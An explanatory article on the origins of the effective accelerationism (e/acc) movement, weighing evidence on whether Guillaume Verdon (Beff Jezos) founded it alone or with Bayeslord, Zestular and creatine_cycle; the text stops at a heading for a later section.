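# Did Guillaume Verdon (Beff Jezos) found effective accelerationism alone?

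## Effective accelerationism and the claim about its founder

Effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is a movement that wants faster technological progress, especially in artificial intelligence, and opposes most attempts to slow it or control it centrally. It began on Twitter in May 2022. Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who posts as Beff Jezos (a play on Jeff Bezos), was one of several people who started it, most of whom the public knows only by pseudonyms. He became the best known of them, and podcast hosts, journalists and event organisers often call him its founder, which wrongly suggests that he started the movement alone.

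### What e/acc holds

In December 2023, Lex Fridman interviewed Verdon on his podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*) and read out four goals from a Substack post about e/acc: harness more energy, which for now means nuclear fission; adopt policies that favour population growth and economic growth; build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability; and develop transport to other planets and stars. E/accs also measure progress by energy, and talk of climbing the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they command power equal to all the sunlight that reaches their planet, the whole output of their star, or that of a galaxy. On regulation, Verdon told Fridman that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does. He said customers will then pick the reliable systems, with better results than rules which the big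 companies help to write. Fridman objected that markets suffer from poor information, manipulation and bad faith. Verdon's answer was free speech and the free flow of information, which addresses poor information better than it addresses manipulation or bad faith.

The programme rests on an argument from physics that Beff Jezos and a second pseudonymous account, Bayeslord, set out in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on dissipative adaptation, the idea that matter under a flow of energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture and disperse more of that energy. They see life as one such form, evolution as a special case of the same process, and intelligence as a faster version of it, because a creature that can spot patterns finds resources sooner. They call companies and states "meta-organisms" and consider capitalism,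 which moves resources towards those companies and states that are useful to civilisation, a form of intelligence.

Beff Jezos and Bayeslord base their political argument on a theorem by the geneticist Ronald Fisher, which states that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness within it. They argue that regulation and central planning reduce variance and so slow the adaptation that produced civilisation. But Fisher's theorem is about heritable differences among organisms, and they apply it to firms and cultures without showing that the same conditions hold there.

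Even if the universe favours an outcome, it also doesn't follow that people ought to pursue it. A reader made this objection in a comment under the July 2022 notes, imagining a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her death is the "will of the universe" and lectures her on the nitrogen cycle instead. Verdon told Fridman that thermodynamics applies whether people like it or not. If so, it is not obvious why a movement is necessary. His reply, in effect, is "hyperstition", the idea that believing in a future makes it more likely. On this view, pessimism about technology can do damage, and optimism is worth spreading deliberately.

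The name "effective accelerationism" plays on effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways of doing good. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, calls the name a jab at EA. Many effective altruists worry that advanced AI could end in catastrophe, and e/accs lump them in with the wider AI safety field as "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists. Verdon described the dispute to Fridman as a disagreement over the loss function, the machine learning term for the quantity a system learns to minimize. He said effective altruists count pleasure and suffering, while e/accs count energy, which he thinks is much harder to game.

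In a live audio conversation on Twitter in early 2023, Bayeslord gave a more political reason for the hostility to EA, according to a rough transcript, diyhpl.us's *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). Bayeslord cited a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on civilisation's vulnerability to new technologies. In Bayeslord's paraphrase, which the speaker admitted was loose, Bostrom recommends worldwide surveillance, predictive policing and a world government. Bayeslord had begun to find this outcome plausible as people like Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and EA donor, gained money and political influence. The hostility to EA was therefore partly a fear about who would end up in control. It did not extend to all work on AI risk, since both Beff Jezos and Bayeslord have said repeatedly that they support efforts to align AI with human welfare, according to The New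 Atlantis.

### What it took from Nick Land

Accelerationism, a family of theories decades older than e/acc, holds that capitalism and technology drive each other on and that people should speed up the process. It is usually traced to the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who in 1972 asked whether the revolutionary path might be to go further with the market instead of withdrawing from it. In the 1990s Nick Land and a circle of philosophers at the University of Warwick developed this into a view of capitalism as a self-revolutionising machine that was heading for a technological singularity and would leave humanity behind. The critic Benjamin Noys popularised the word "accelerationism" in 2010 as a term of criticism, and a left-wing version followed, whose supporters hoped to use capitalist technology to get past capitalism. By the time e/acc appeared, the political scientist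 Samo Burja could complain that accelerationism was "unfortunately now just a buzzword".

The founders openly acknowledged their debt to Land in 2022. A footnote in their July 2022 notes says that Land had also stressed the view of capitalism as a form of intelligence, in what it calls his founding text for accelerationism. Their whole case against regulation depends on this view. Verdon still held it in 2026, when he told the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, Manifold, that he was "Landian" in considering capitalism literally equivalent to an AI algorithm. The word "hyperstition" also comes from Land's circle. The founders share some of Land's coolness towards the human species too. In the notes, they declare no particular allegiance to biology as the home of intelligence. Beff Jezos considers himself a post-humanist and expects that minds will have to move to other materials to reach the stars.

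They changed the physics and, above all, the mood. In the 2023 conversation, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said that most accelerationists, left or right, want to speed things up so that something breaks. He wanted speed for the sake of more growth and technology, and he asked whether that was e/acc. "Nailed it," Beff Jezos replied. That difference is real and perhaps enough to make e/acc a separate movement. Still, anyone who founded it in 2022 founded at most a new, cheerful branch of accelerationism.

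### Verdon's work

Verdon comes from Montreal and trained as a theoretical physicist. He told Fridman that he had studied black holes, wondered how they encode information, and then moved into quantum machine learning, which uses quantum computers to learn models of systems that ordinary computers represent badly. At the University of Waterloo he helped start TensorFlow Quantum, software that uses neural network training methods to find useful programs for quantum computers. He then worked on quantum computing at Google and later at X, the experimental laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

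Verdon grew frustrated with noise, which a quantum computer must constantly remove to keep its delicate states intact. He came to think that the cost was too high and the timetable too long. In 2022 he and Trevor McCourt, a colleague from TensorFlow Quantum, founded Extropic, which designs chips that use thermodynamics for AI. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) gives its seed funding as about $14 million.

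Verdon's company Extropic and the July 2022 notes draw on the same branch of physics, the thermodynamics of systems that a flow of energy keeps out of equilibrium. Verdon told Fridman that he had written the notes partly as an experiment in applying this physics to society. It is reasonable to suspect that most of the physics in e/acc is his, but this does not establish who contributed the rest.

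### Founder, co-founder, leader

Descriptions of Verdon's role differ more than they first appear to. The strongest in common use are "the founder" and "creator". The Lex Fridman Podcast's page for episode #407 calls him "founder of e/acc", and in his spoken introduction Fridman called Beff Jezos "the creator" of the movement. The investor Joe Lonsdale makes a similar claim in presenting an interview with Verdon, writing that "he started e/acc" as a counterforce to the doomers.

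The word "co-founder" implies at least one other founder. *Beff Jezos*, a speaker biography from the technology festival Deep Tech Week, describes Verdon as "co-founder and leading voice". Verdon also used the word in the interview that Fridman opened by calling him the creator, referring to Bayeslord as "my co-founder of e/acc".

Descriptions of Verdon as a leader of effective accelerationism don't establish how the movement began, because someone who joined late could also be a leader. Forbes used "The Leader" in its headline when it disclosed in December 2023 that Verdon was Beff Jezos. Later that month Fortune (2023) called him "one of the leaders", and the philosopher Émile Torres, in Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, called him "one of the thought leaders".

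No established source seems to have written that Verdon founded e/acc "single-handedly". That idea is mostly inferred from the phrase "the founder", which is weaker evidence than it looks because people use the singular loosely. For example, Deep Tech Week lists Verdon as "Founder, Extropic" and says that he founded the company, while Reason calls him its co-founder. Nobody would take the first description to mean that McCourt was not a co-founder. Many of those who write "the founder of e/acc" have probably not considered whether there were others, and mean the one whose name they know. But readers can hardly tell, and those who see only that phrase will believe Verdon founded e/acc alone.

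### What founding a leaderless movement consists of

E/acc has none of the records that show who founded a company, such as a dated registration or a list of shareholders. Verdon told Fridman that there was "no formal org whatsoever", that he should not control the movement in any way, and that people were free to "fork" it, a programmers' term for copying a project and taking it in a new direction. The best-known fork is d/acc, from Vitalik Buterin, the co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Verdon described it as a search for middle ground between e/acc and its opponents. Without a formal organization, founding a movement can only mean having done certain things early on. Four things could count as founding e/acc, and one person need not have done them all.

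One contribution is giving the movement its name, which takes little work but may have been decisive for e/acc. In the 2023 conversation, Bayeslord said that a great many people already held the beliefs and lacked only a label, and that the label the group chose was something of a joke, which then went viral. Bayeslord is an insider, however, and was explaining the movement's success after the event.

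Another part of founding a movement is writing the first statement that outsiders can read and quote. For e/acc, that was an essay of 31 May 2022. The notes that worked out the doctrine, with the thermodynamics and Fisher's theorem, followed on 10 July. Anyone who treats those notes as the founding document will credit their two authors, but starting from the May essay means crediting someone else.

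Winning followers is the hardest of the four to credit to particular people, because it took months and consisted largely of jokes, arguments and late-night talk. Bayeslord thought it helped that the group was too busy to write long rebuttals. They published bare principles that left critics little to attack, which Bayeslord called an unintentional experiment. Verdon described a more deliberate approach to Fridman, saying the founders wrapped serious ideas in memes because it is very hard to argue with a cartoon frog and keep one's dignity. A large, entertaining account helps a great deal in either case, and Beff Jezos had about 50,000 followers when Forbes identified him.

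This kind of recruitment overlaps with leadership, so the two are easy to confuse. Verdon was the movement's most visible member at the end of 2023 and may well have been its chief recruiter from the beginning. His visibility is much weaker evidence about who chose the name or wrote the first essay a year and a half earlier, when the conversations took place at three or four in the morning and, by Bayeslord's estimate, involved five to twenty people.

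## 2022: who named the movement and wrote its first texts

### Before the name

E/acc came out of Twitter Spaces, Twitter's live group audio conversations. Verdon had set up anonymous accounts and spent time in these conversations, where he met Bayeslord and "a few other guys", he recalled in the March 2023 conversation that diyhpl.us transcribed. They talked about the meaning of life and where everything was heading, and bonded over mocking effective altruists, AI safety researchers and anyone else they considered a hall monitor. Bayeslord recalled that they began to set out what they believed over "a month or two" of these small late-night conversations.

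Bayeslord described discussing Bostrom's paper on dangerous technologies with Beff Jezos "last January" as part of e/acc's origin. If that means January 2022, as it probably does, the two were already working out their opposition to central control about four months before the movement had a name. But both accounts of this period were given from memory, most of a year later, by the two participants who were still around.

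### The posts of 30 May to 1 June

The written record starts with a joking Twitter post. The account creatine_cycle announced that it had "invented a new philosophy with the boys", added "nbd" (no big deal), and tagged Zestular, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord. Zestular replied with the name "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet culture, reproduces a screenshot of the exchange. It shows that Zestular replied within about two minutes of the post, at 12:12 a.m. on 31 May 2022. The screenshot gives no time zone, so it may still have been 30 May in San Francisco.

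This exchange is the best single piece of evidence about who started e/acc. It dates from the moment itself, before the movement was worth taking credit for, and creatine_cycle presented the philosophy as the work of four people. (Know Your Meme's own text lists only three as taking credit and leaves out Bayeslord, whom creatine_cycle had tagged along with the others.)

The screenshot is weaker evidence that Zestular thought of the name unaided. The group had apparently just been talking, and Zestular could have been typing a phrase that somebody else had said aloud. Verdon's recollection removes most of that doubt. He told the March 2023 audience that effective altruism was popular, that the group had decided to troll it a bit, and that he thought "Zesty" had named the result. He hedged, and the transcript is rough, with some speakers marked only by question marks. Still, he credited someone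 else when he could easily have claimed the name himself or said "we", and his memory agrees with the screenshot. Zestular very probably named the movement, and later accounts that credit the name to Beff Jezos and Bayeslord are very probably wrong.

It is harder to tell what creatine_cycle contributed. The post shows that creatine_cycle took part in the conversation and was the first to tell the public about it, a few moments before the movement had a name. Neither Verdon nor Bayeslord mentioned the account in March 2023, unless Verdon meant it as one of the "few other guys".

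Beff Jezos posted his own announcement before the end of the month. "Introducing effective accelerationism," he wrote, describing it as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere" and hoping that readers would "join us". According to The New Atlantis, he later admitted that he had meant this partly as a "shitpost", a deliberately unserious post. At 3:20 a.m. on 1 June, he wrote more combatively that effective accelerationism is what happens when machine learning engineers have had enough of "technocrats and authoritarians" who want to be AI's gatekeepers, and that anyone unwilling to help "unleash the beast" should get out of the way.

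That second post seems to describe Verdon's own situation. In *Ep 76*, Lonsdale describes him as the quantum deep learning lead at Google X before he launched Extropic. In March 2023 Verdon said that he and his friends had "cooked up" e/acc as a revolt by talented engineers at big technology companies against the bureaucracy above them, and he urged such engineers to quit and build a company. This was his reason for wanting a movement. Judging from the same conversation, Bayeslord's reason had more to do with world government and surveillance.

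### Zestular's essay

On 31 May Zestular published the first long statement of e/acc in the Substack newsletter "swarthy's sensibles". In it, Zestular defended e/acc against what Zestular considered misconceptions, in particular that it was the same as effective altruism or right-wing accelerationism, and set out the position in ten numbered points.

The list starts with the goal that humanity should preserve "the light of consciousness". The phrase comes from a 2018 Elon Musk post about settling other planets, which Zestular embedded in the essay. Zestular then claims that technology and market forces, joined into one word, "technocapital", are growing in power and nothing can stop them. In Zestular's view, technology is also leverage, and as it advances it becomes easier to wipe out all conscious life in this part of the universe, but trying to stall progress carries its own risks. Meanwhile,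 society is changing quickly, making it less stable and more prone to "mind viruses". According to Zestular, whoever first brings in AI and technocapital, and controls their "hyper-parameters" (the settings that engineers choose before a machine learning system starts to learn), will have immense influence over the future of consciousness.

Zestular then declares, in capital letters, that humans have agency right now and can affect how this turning point arrives. The tenth point defines effective accelerationism as ideas and practices for making the "technocapital singularity" as likely as possible, along with the flourishing of whatever consciousness emerges. This singularity is the limit towards which technology and markets accelerate as they drive each other.

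Insisting on human agency a few lines after calling the process unstoppable is consistent if people can influence how the process unfolds but can't halt it. Bayeslord took roughly that position in a post from 30 May, which Zestular also embedded. Bayeslord admitted to being "a bit apprehensive" and understood why others were too, but argued that the process was not slowing down and that nobody could re-engineer the economy or melt the GPUs, the chips that train AI. Every problem would therefore have to be solved "online", which to an engineer usually means while the system is running. The tone of e/acc's first essay is much more worried than the movement's later reputation would suggest.

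Accounts of who wrote the May newsletter conflict. In one common version, four pseudonymous authors published it together. Mother Jones similarly attributes a "key text" to "Jezos and a group of co-authors" and quotes from it a hope for "silicon-based awareness". That phrase does not occur in the July 2022 notes, so the text is probably Zestular's essay or a later repost of it. Know Your Meme, however, shows the essay on Zestular's newsletter under the display name "swarthy", and links to an archived copy. Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, who had the most reason to claim a share of the essay, credited only one author in July, when they sent their readers to "the original post by Swarthy".

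Zestular wrote the essay, but all four accounts in the conversation behind it are sometimes mistakenly credited as authors. The mistake is understandable, because the essay includes posts by two of the others, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, who can fairly be called contributors in the sense that Zestular quoted them. In his post, dated 31 May, Beff Jezos wrote that "in our conversation" the group had concentrated on post-humanist angles. He described a "fractal optimization algorithm" that had created life, intelligence and every "meta-organism", and added that effective accelerationism aimed to extend the reach of this adaptation. The post contains the core of the argument in the July notes, so Beff Jezos had worked that out within a day or so of the movement getting its name, and the argument first appeared in Zestular's essay.

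Santiago Cortés wrote *E/acc rising* just after Forbes identified Verdon. The article gives the movement's aim in the exact words of Zestular's tenth point, but it doesn't mention Zestular, and it dates the canonical texts only from July 2022.

### The July 2022 notes

Beff Jezos and Bayeslord published their notes on 10 July, presenting them as quickly assembled points from "our public and private conversations" about the thinking behind e/acc. The notes are nonetheless the movement's first worked-out doctrine, a single argument that starts with molecules and ends with AI policy.

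The chain begins with England's dissipative adaptation. As their authority the two authors cite a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", a name that runs together several separate results in statistical physics. The most relevant of them is the physicist Gavin Crooks's theorem of 1999. Suppose an outside force drives a system from one state to another at temperature T. Crooks compared the probability that this takes an amount of work W with the probability that the same process, run in reverse, gives that work back:

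P(forward, W) / P(reverse, −W) = exp[(W − ΔF) / kT]

Here ΔF is the change in the system's free energy (the energy available to do work), and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The difference W − ΔF is the work the process wastes. This difference is in an exponent, so a process that wastes slightly more energy is much less likely to run backwards. England's idea builds on this asymmetry, which works as a ratchet.

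Beff Jezos and Bayeslord went further and wrote that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to entropy, or disorder. Crooks's equation doesn't establish that, because it compares a process with its own reverse and doesn't rank all possible futures. Where matter ends up also depends on how quickly the competing processes run.

From there they extended the argument through evolution and intelligence to companies, states and capitalism. They also supposed that consciousness would appear once intelligence passed some threshold of scale, like water turning to ice. By the time the argument reaches capitalism, it no longer uses physics. Physicists can measure free energy in joules, but the notes go from "free energy" to "utility/energy" and then to plain "utility", which has no such unit. The step from cells to corporations may be a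 good analogy, but it isn't proven the way a theorem is.

The strongest part of the notes is the argument about control. Beff Jezos and Bayeslord used Fisher's theorem to argue that a system needs variety to adapt, then gave several reasons why regulators fail at steering an economy. They argued that regulators see only part of what is going on and rely on simple models, which follow the consequences of a rule for only a step or two. Even total surveillance would not solve this, because regulators would still have to reduce a chaotic system to a description that humans can understand. A hierarchy also breaks down if the people at the top are corrupt or if information decays on its way up to them. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar case about scattered knowledge in 1945 without using thermodynamics, and a reader can accept this part of the notes while rejecting everything about the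 will of the universe.

Even so, Fisher's theorem proves less about AI than the authors wanted. A population learns from variety only if it survives the bad results. Verdon conceded in March 2023 that more variance brings "more potential for downside", but he thought the possible gains justified it. People who expect advanced AI to threaten human extinction reject that trade, and the theorem has no bearing on which side is right.

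The argument ends with the case for leaving biology behind. Most free energy lies beyond the solar system, so intelligence has to spread there. Beff Jezos and Bayeslord compared attachment to the human form with the old belief that the sun goes round the earth. They added that humans would never have existed if every ancestral species had feared its own offshoots. This is true, but humans would now be the ancestral species, and the argument gives the offshoots more reason to welcome the change than it gives humans.

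Although the notes were written jointly, they attribute post-humanism to Beff Jezos by name and leave Bayeslord's view open. They say that "Parts of e/acc (e.g. Beff)" consider themselves post-humanists.

The notes don't otherwise mark who wrote which part, but the physics seems to be mostly Verdon's and the politics shared. The thermodynamics at the start matches Verdon's training and his post of 31 May. He probably contributed Fisher's theorem too, since he was the one who explained it in the March 2023 conversation. The case against central control looks shared. Bayeslord said in the same conversation that it was hubris to think anyone could write down rules for so complex a system, and the notes' criticism of a "panopticon" resembles Bayeslord's worry about worldwide surveillance.

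### What Verdon and Bayeslord remembered

When someone in the March 2023 conversation asked how e/acc had started, Verdon answered first. He said he had been working on "some nugget of it" his whole life, "to some extent". He explained that physicists can reason themselves into nihilism, because there seems to be no point in doing anything if the universe is going to run down to a uniform state. He said he got out of it by understanding the forces that had produced life and intelligence, and where they were leading.

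This is the best evidence that Verdon contributed more than the others. It would explain how the group had a physical theory of civilisation only six weeks after naming its philosophy. But it is Verdon's recollection of his own thoughts, and he offered no earlier writing to support it. It also concerns the origin of the ideas rather than of the movement, which by his own account began when he met other people who disliked the same things.

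Verdon and Bayeslord remembered the launch differently. Verdon described e/acc as something "designed", a "memetic warfare weapon of positivity". Switching from "we" to "I", he said he had wanted to spread a viral ideology of optimism because talented friends had become depressed about the future. Bayeslord remembered the name as a joke and its spread as a surprise. Bayeslord's account better fits the posts of 31 May, which included "nbd" and got a handful of likes, and Verdon's own admission about the shitpost. Verdon may well have had serious purposes from the start, but the design probably became clearer to him after the movement had spread.

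Verdon's and Bayeslord's accounts both put the people then speaking near the centre, and Zestular wasn't there to give another account. After Verdon mentioned Zestular, someone said, "He's lost to the wind." Bayeslord explained that Zestular was in an "off-cycle" from Twitter.

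## 2023: from several pseudonymous founders to one named man

### Two founders on a podcast

By early 2023, only two of e/acc's four pseudonymous founders were still speaking for it in public. On 11 March, Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023) introduced Bayeslord and Beff Jezos as "anonymous founders" of the movement. They debated AI safety for more than two hours with the AI podcast host Nathan Labenz. The episode description lists Bayeslord first and misspells the other guest's name as "Beff Jezoz", so neither was obviously the more prominent. It doesn't mention the other two founders, Zestular and creatine_cycle. It doesn't describe the guests as the only founders, but listeners had no reason to suspect that there were more.

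Zestular and creatine_cycle therefore dropped out of accounts of the founding almost nine months before Forbes named Verdon, so the unmasking can't explain their absence. The most likely reason is that Bayeslord and Beff Jezos had signed the July 2022 notes and kept appearing publicly to talk about them, while Zestular had drifted away from Twitter. Nobody seems to have explained publicly what became of creatine_cycle.

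The movement grew quickly that year. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose recalled in *The Automation Race* that when he first heard of e/acc, around late 2022, it seemed to consist mainly of bored tech workers who gathered late at night. A few months later, Andreessen joined their conversations on Twitter and declared himself a believer. Garry Tan, the head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, expressed support, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, jokingly told Beff Jezos "you cannot out-accelerate me". In September, months before anyone published Beff Jezos's real name, Tan co-hosted a panel on e/acc at which, according to Mother Jones, Jezos appeared on a screen as a muscular, bare-chested avatar.

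Andreessen still gave the two accounts equal credit in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which he published on 16 October on the website of his venture capital firm, a16z. It ends with a list of 56 "patron saints", whose work he recommends in place of footnotes. @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord come first and second only because the list is alphabetical by first name or handle and the @ sign sorts before the letter A. Andreessen was crediting them as writers and didn't call either of them a founder. Neither Zestular nor creatine_cycle is on the list.

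### The unmasking

On 1 December 2023, Forbes published an article by Emily Baker-White about the identity of @BasedBeffJezos, whom the headline called "The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement". A post on the forum The Motte, *E/acc and the political compass of AI war*, quotes the article's main findings. Forbes first matched details that Beff Jezos had revealed about himself with public facts about Verdon. Catalin Grigoras, who directs the National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver, then compared recordings of Beff Jezos with talks that Verdon had given. According to Forbes, he found that the speaker in one of the recordings was 2,954,870 times more likely to be Verdon than anyone else.

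That figure is easy to misread. Experts in voice comparison usually calculate a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of hearing such a close match if the two speakers are the same person, divided by its probability if they are different people. It becomes the odds of having the right man only when combined with the other evidence:

odds after the comparison = likelihood ratio × odds before it

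If Grigoras's figure is a ratio of this kind, its effect depends on how likely Verdon was to be Beff Jezos before the comparison. The matching details had already made him the obvious candidate, and even starting odds of 1 to 100 would have risen to nearly 30,000 to 1. If Forbes had picked him at random from three million people, the odds would have ended up about even. Verdon then settled the question by confirming that he was Jezos.

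Verdon described that week on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He first heard about the reporting from his investors, whom the journalists had contacted. The reporter he dealt with on the Thursday didn't have all the information, he said, but colleagues at Forbes then pooled their notes. They had also gone through company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and, he said, his private Facebook account. Feeling "cornered", he decided to announce who he was and what his company did.

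Forbes said that naming him was in the public interest because his influence was growing. Verdon, who had just reached 50,000 followers, asked Fridman where the line was supposed to be. Pirate Wires (2023), a technology publication that was furious with Forbes, argued that he had too little influence to justify naming him, yet called him the "unofficial leader" of the community. The blogger Scott Alexander, whose own real name had become public against his wishes, disagreed with Beff Jezos about AI but promised in *Open Thread 305* not to link to Forbes for at least a year. He also called Verdon an "accelerationist leader". Forbes and two of its critics thus agreed that Verdon led the movement, but they didn't need to know its history to say so.

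Forbes also had a reason to stress his importance, since the case for naming one member of a pseudonymous group is much stronger if that member leads it. This doesn't mean Forbes exaggerated, but its evidence concerned who ran the account and didn't establish how many people had founded e/acc.

The word "founder" soon replaced "leader". The post on The Motte reproduces the Forbes headline, but introduces the article as the unmasking of "the founder" of e/acc. Verdon's first statements after the article, which the post also quotes, probably encouraged this reading. As Beff Jezos, he wrote that he had started Extropic "around the same time as founding e/acc". Under his own name, he wrote that he had set out 18 months earlier to build new paradigms for both culture and computing. Eighteen months earlier was June 2022, so the date fits. A co-founder can truthfully speak of "founding" something,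 but in these passages Verdon credits McCourt as his co-founder on TensorFlow Quantum and doesn't mention Bayeslord.

### What the press called him

Over the next month, publications covering the story described e/acc's origin differently, and several referred to more than one founder. Mother Jones wrote on 6 December that the movement "began with a few anonymous Twitter accounts" and called Beff Jezos one of those that had helped to popularise it. Verdon's name appears only in a parenthesis. The article refers to Altman's brief removal from OpenAI in November as "this month's", so most of it was probably written before Forbes published. The plural "accounts" may partly reflect how e/acc looked when none of its founders had been publicly named.

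Two days later came Upstream's *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc, and why crypto will save AI* (2023), a podcast episode with almost the same people as the one in March, including Erik Torenberg, Dan Romero and Labenz. In the description, Beff Jezos is oddly "the anonymous co-founder" of e/acc, though his name had become public a week earlier, and Bayeslord is "his e/acc cofounder". Bayeslord was still credited as a founder but had a smaller role. In March Bayeslord had been the first-named guest, and now was one of several people listening to Beff Jezos tell "the inside story", which is unsurprising because Beff Jezos was in the news that week.

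Of these accounts, Roose's column of 10 December most clearly describes several founders. He attributed e/acc's manifesto to "e/acc's founders", all of whom, he wrote, used joke pseudonyms "like" Bayeslord and Based Beff Jezos, a wording that allows for others. But to explain why they had started the movement, he quoted only Verdon, who said he had wanted an ideology "where the engineers and builders are heroes". Verdon had declined an interview, so Roose took the quotation from a transcript of an earlier conversation on Twitter. The column identifies Verdon as a 31-year-old French-Canadian physicist but Bayeslord only by pseudonym.

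Steve Mollman's *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space* (2023), published in Fortune on 30 December, drew on the Fridman interview released the day before, in which Fridman called Beff Jezos the movement's creator. Mollman called Verdon "one of the leaders" rather than the creator, and noted that he had been speaking openly as himself since the unmasking.

None of these four called Verdon the sole founder, or even "the founder". The belief that he started e/acc alone comes more from sources like Lex Fridman's nearly three-hour podcast interview with him, the one founder who could appear on camera under his own name.

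### What Verdon told Lex Fridman

Fridman credited e/acc to one person from the start. He used "creator" in his introduction and "founder" in the show notes, described Beff Jezos as a meme account "that started a movement", and later spoke of the movement "that you mentioned that you started". Verdon didn't correct him, and his own first explanation was also in the singular. He said that pessimism about technology was spreading in late 2021 and early 2022 because algorithms amplified it, and that he felt a responsibility to "engineer a movement of viral optimism about the future".

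About twenty minutes in, Fridman asked how the unmasking had happened. Verdon began with the manifesto, which he said he had written "with my co-founder of e/acc", an account called Bayeslord that was "still anonymous, luckily and hopefully forever". Fridman asked whether he was Bayeslord too, which would have meant that the co-founder was Verdon himself, and Verdon said no. Bayeslord and Beff Jezos had talked to each other in live audio in front of an audience, and had appeared together on the March and December podcasts, so it is very unlikely that Verdon was both.

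Fridman moved on without asking what Bayeslord had contributed or whether there were other founders. The remark is still the most useful one in the interview on who founded e/acc, because Verdon mentioned a co-founder without being asked, which reduced his own credit. In March, he had similarly credited Zestular with the movement's name.

For the rest of the conversation he switched between "I" and "we", sometimes within one sentence. He said of Silicon Valley's arguments over regulation, "I thought that the balance was lacking, and so we created this movement," describing the concern as his own but the founding as joint. Near the end he called the July 2022 notes "my experimentation", though he had written them with Bayeslord.

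His remark about a basement is less reliable. Fridman asked whether he worried that someone might start a revolution from a basement with an army of bots. Verdon replied, "Technically, e/acc was started in a basement." He explained that he had left big tech, moved back in with his parents, sold his car, bought "about 100K of GPUs" and started building. Fridman called this the "heroic story of one man in their basement".

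The story is mainly about Extropic, since starting a movement on Twitter doesn't require graphics processors. In everyone's account of 2022, including Verdon's, e/acc came out of group conversations. The timing is also uncertain. Earlier in the interview, Verdon said he wrote the manifesto around the time he founded his company and worked at X, where secrecy was the norm. He may have been in his parents' basement for some of those conversations, with the other founders presumably taking part from elsewhere.

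Verdon also talked a good deal about decentralisation, by which he meant two different things. For most of the first ninety minutes, he meant that many organisations should share control of AI, so that nobody could bring down the whole system by corrupting a few people. His example was OpenAI, where he thought a couple of board members had nearly destroyed the company a few weeks earlier. This argument was about the AI industry and has no bearing on how e/acc was founded or run.

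Verdon discussed the movement itself only later, after Fridman read out a description of e/acc as a "memetic optimism virus" that spreads "in a decentralized fashion". He called it a "very thin cultural framework" on which people could build more opinionated versions. He wanted many variants, so that the movement would be "very hard to pinpoint and stop". When Fridman asked whether e/acc was a cult, Verdon admitted that its members sometimes do cult-like things for fun, but said that cults don't let people leave and start competitors, while e/acc encourages them to. He described his own part as modest, saying, "I just put out tweets and certain blog posts."

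This doesn't settle how many people founded e/acc, because one person can start something and then let others take it where they like. It also fits poorly with what he had said about the unmasking. He had told Fridman that executives at AI companies cared what his community thought, and that they now knew "where to apply pressure to silence me or maybe the community". Verdon said only "maybe", but if pressure on him could silence everyone else, e/acc depended on him much more than a leaderless movement should.

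### Why one name remained

No source explains how Verdon came to stand for the whole group, so any explanation is an inference. The best clue is his unmasking in December 2023. Before then, he and Bayeslord were both pseudonymous, had both signed the July notes, and usually received credit together. The unmasking made only Verdon's legal name, face and career public, and the descriptions of him as sole creator or founder came afterwards.

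Within a month of the Forbes article, Verdon appeared on video under his own name on the Lex Fridman Podcast. His career probably mattered more than this visibility, because it made him a more credible author of e/acc's doctrine. The writer on The Motte predicted that the exposure would help him, since people would find it harder to dismiss him as a joker playing a role once they knew he was a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. A doctrine built on thermodynamics also looks like the work of the group's physicist, even when two people signed it.

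His company gave journalists another reason to write about him. Verdon told Fridman that Extropic hadn't planned to announce itself that month, but that the exposure forced it to. The public therefore learned about him and the start-up at almost the same time. A profile of Extropic's founder naturally mentions e/acc, and "founder of Extropic and e/acc" is a convenient phrase. Mentioning an unidentified co-founder takes another sentence, which an editor short of space will probably cut.

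Verdon's following was growing too. Forbes counted 50,000 followers, and he had 67,100 by the time Santiago Cortés wrote about the unmasking shortly afterwards. Santiago Cortés noted that e/acc called itself leaderless, but described Beff Jezos as its "most recognizable figure".

The unmasking can't be the whole explanation. Forbes investigated Beff Jezos presumably because he was already the most prominent of the founders, and the avatar at Tan's panel suggests he was comfortable with that prominence. The writer on The Motte also claimed that many people in Silicon Valley had known who he was, and that he had lately been careless about hiding it, funding a party and selling merchandise. If so, Forbes greatly widened an existing gap in prominence between him and the other founders.

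Bayeslord had good reason to stay anonymous, since Verdon's case had just shown that a pseudonymous poster could lose his anonymity by gaining a large following. Verdon said he hoped his co-founder would keep theirs. Bayeslord could still talk on podcasts, as the Upstream episode shows, but couldn't be interviewed in person by Fridman without giving up the pseudonym.

The effect is visible in later accounts of Andreessen's manifesto. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* says Andreessen named @BasedBeffJezos a "patron saint" of techno-optimism. That is accurate, but it leaves out @bayeslord, whom Andreessen listed on the next line.

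## 2024 to 2026: founder, co-founder or leader

### Bayeslord as "e/acc founder"

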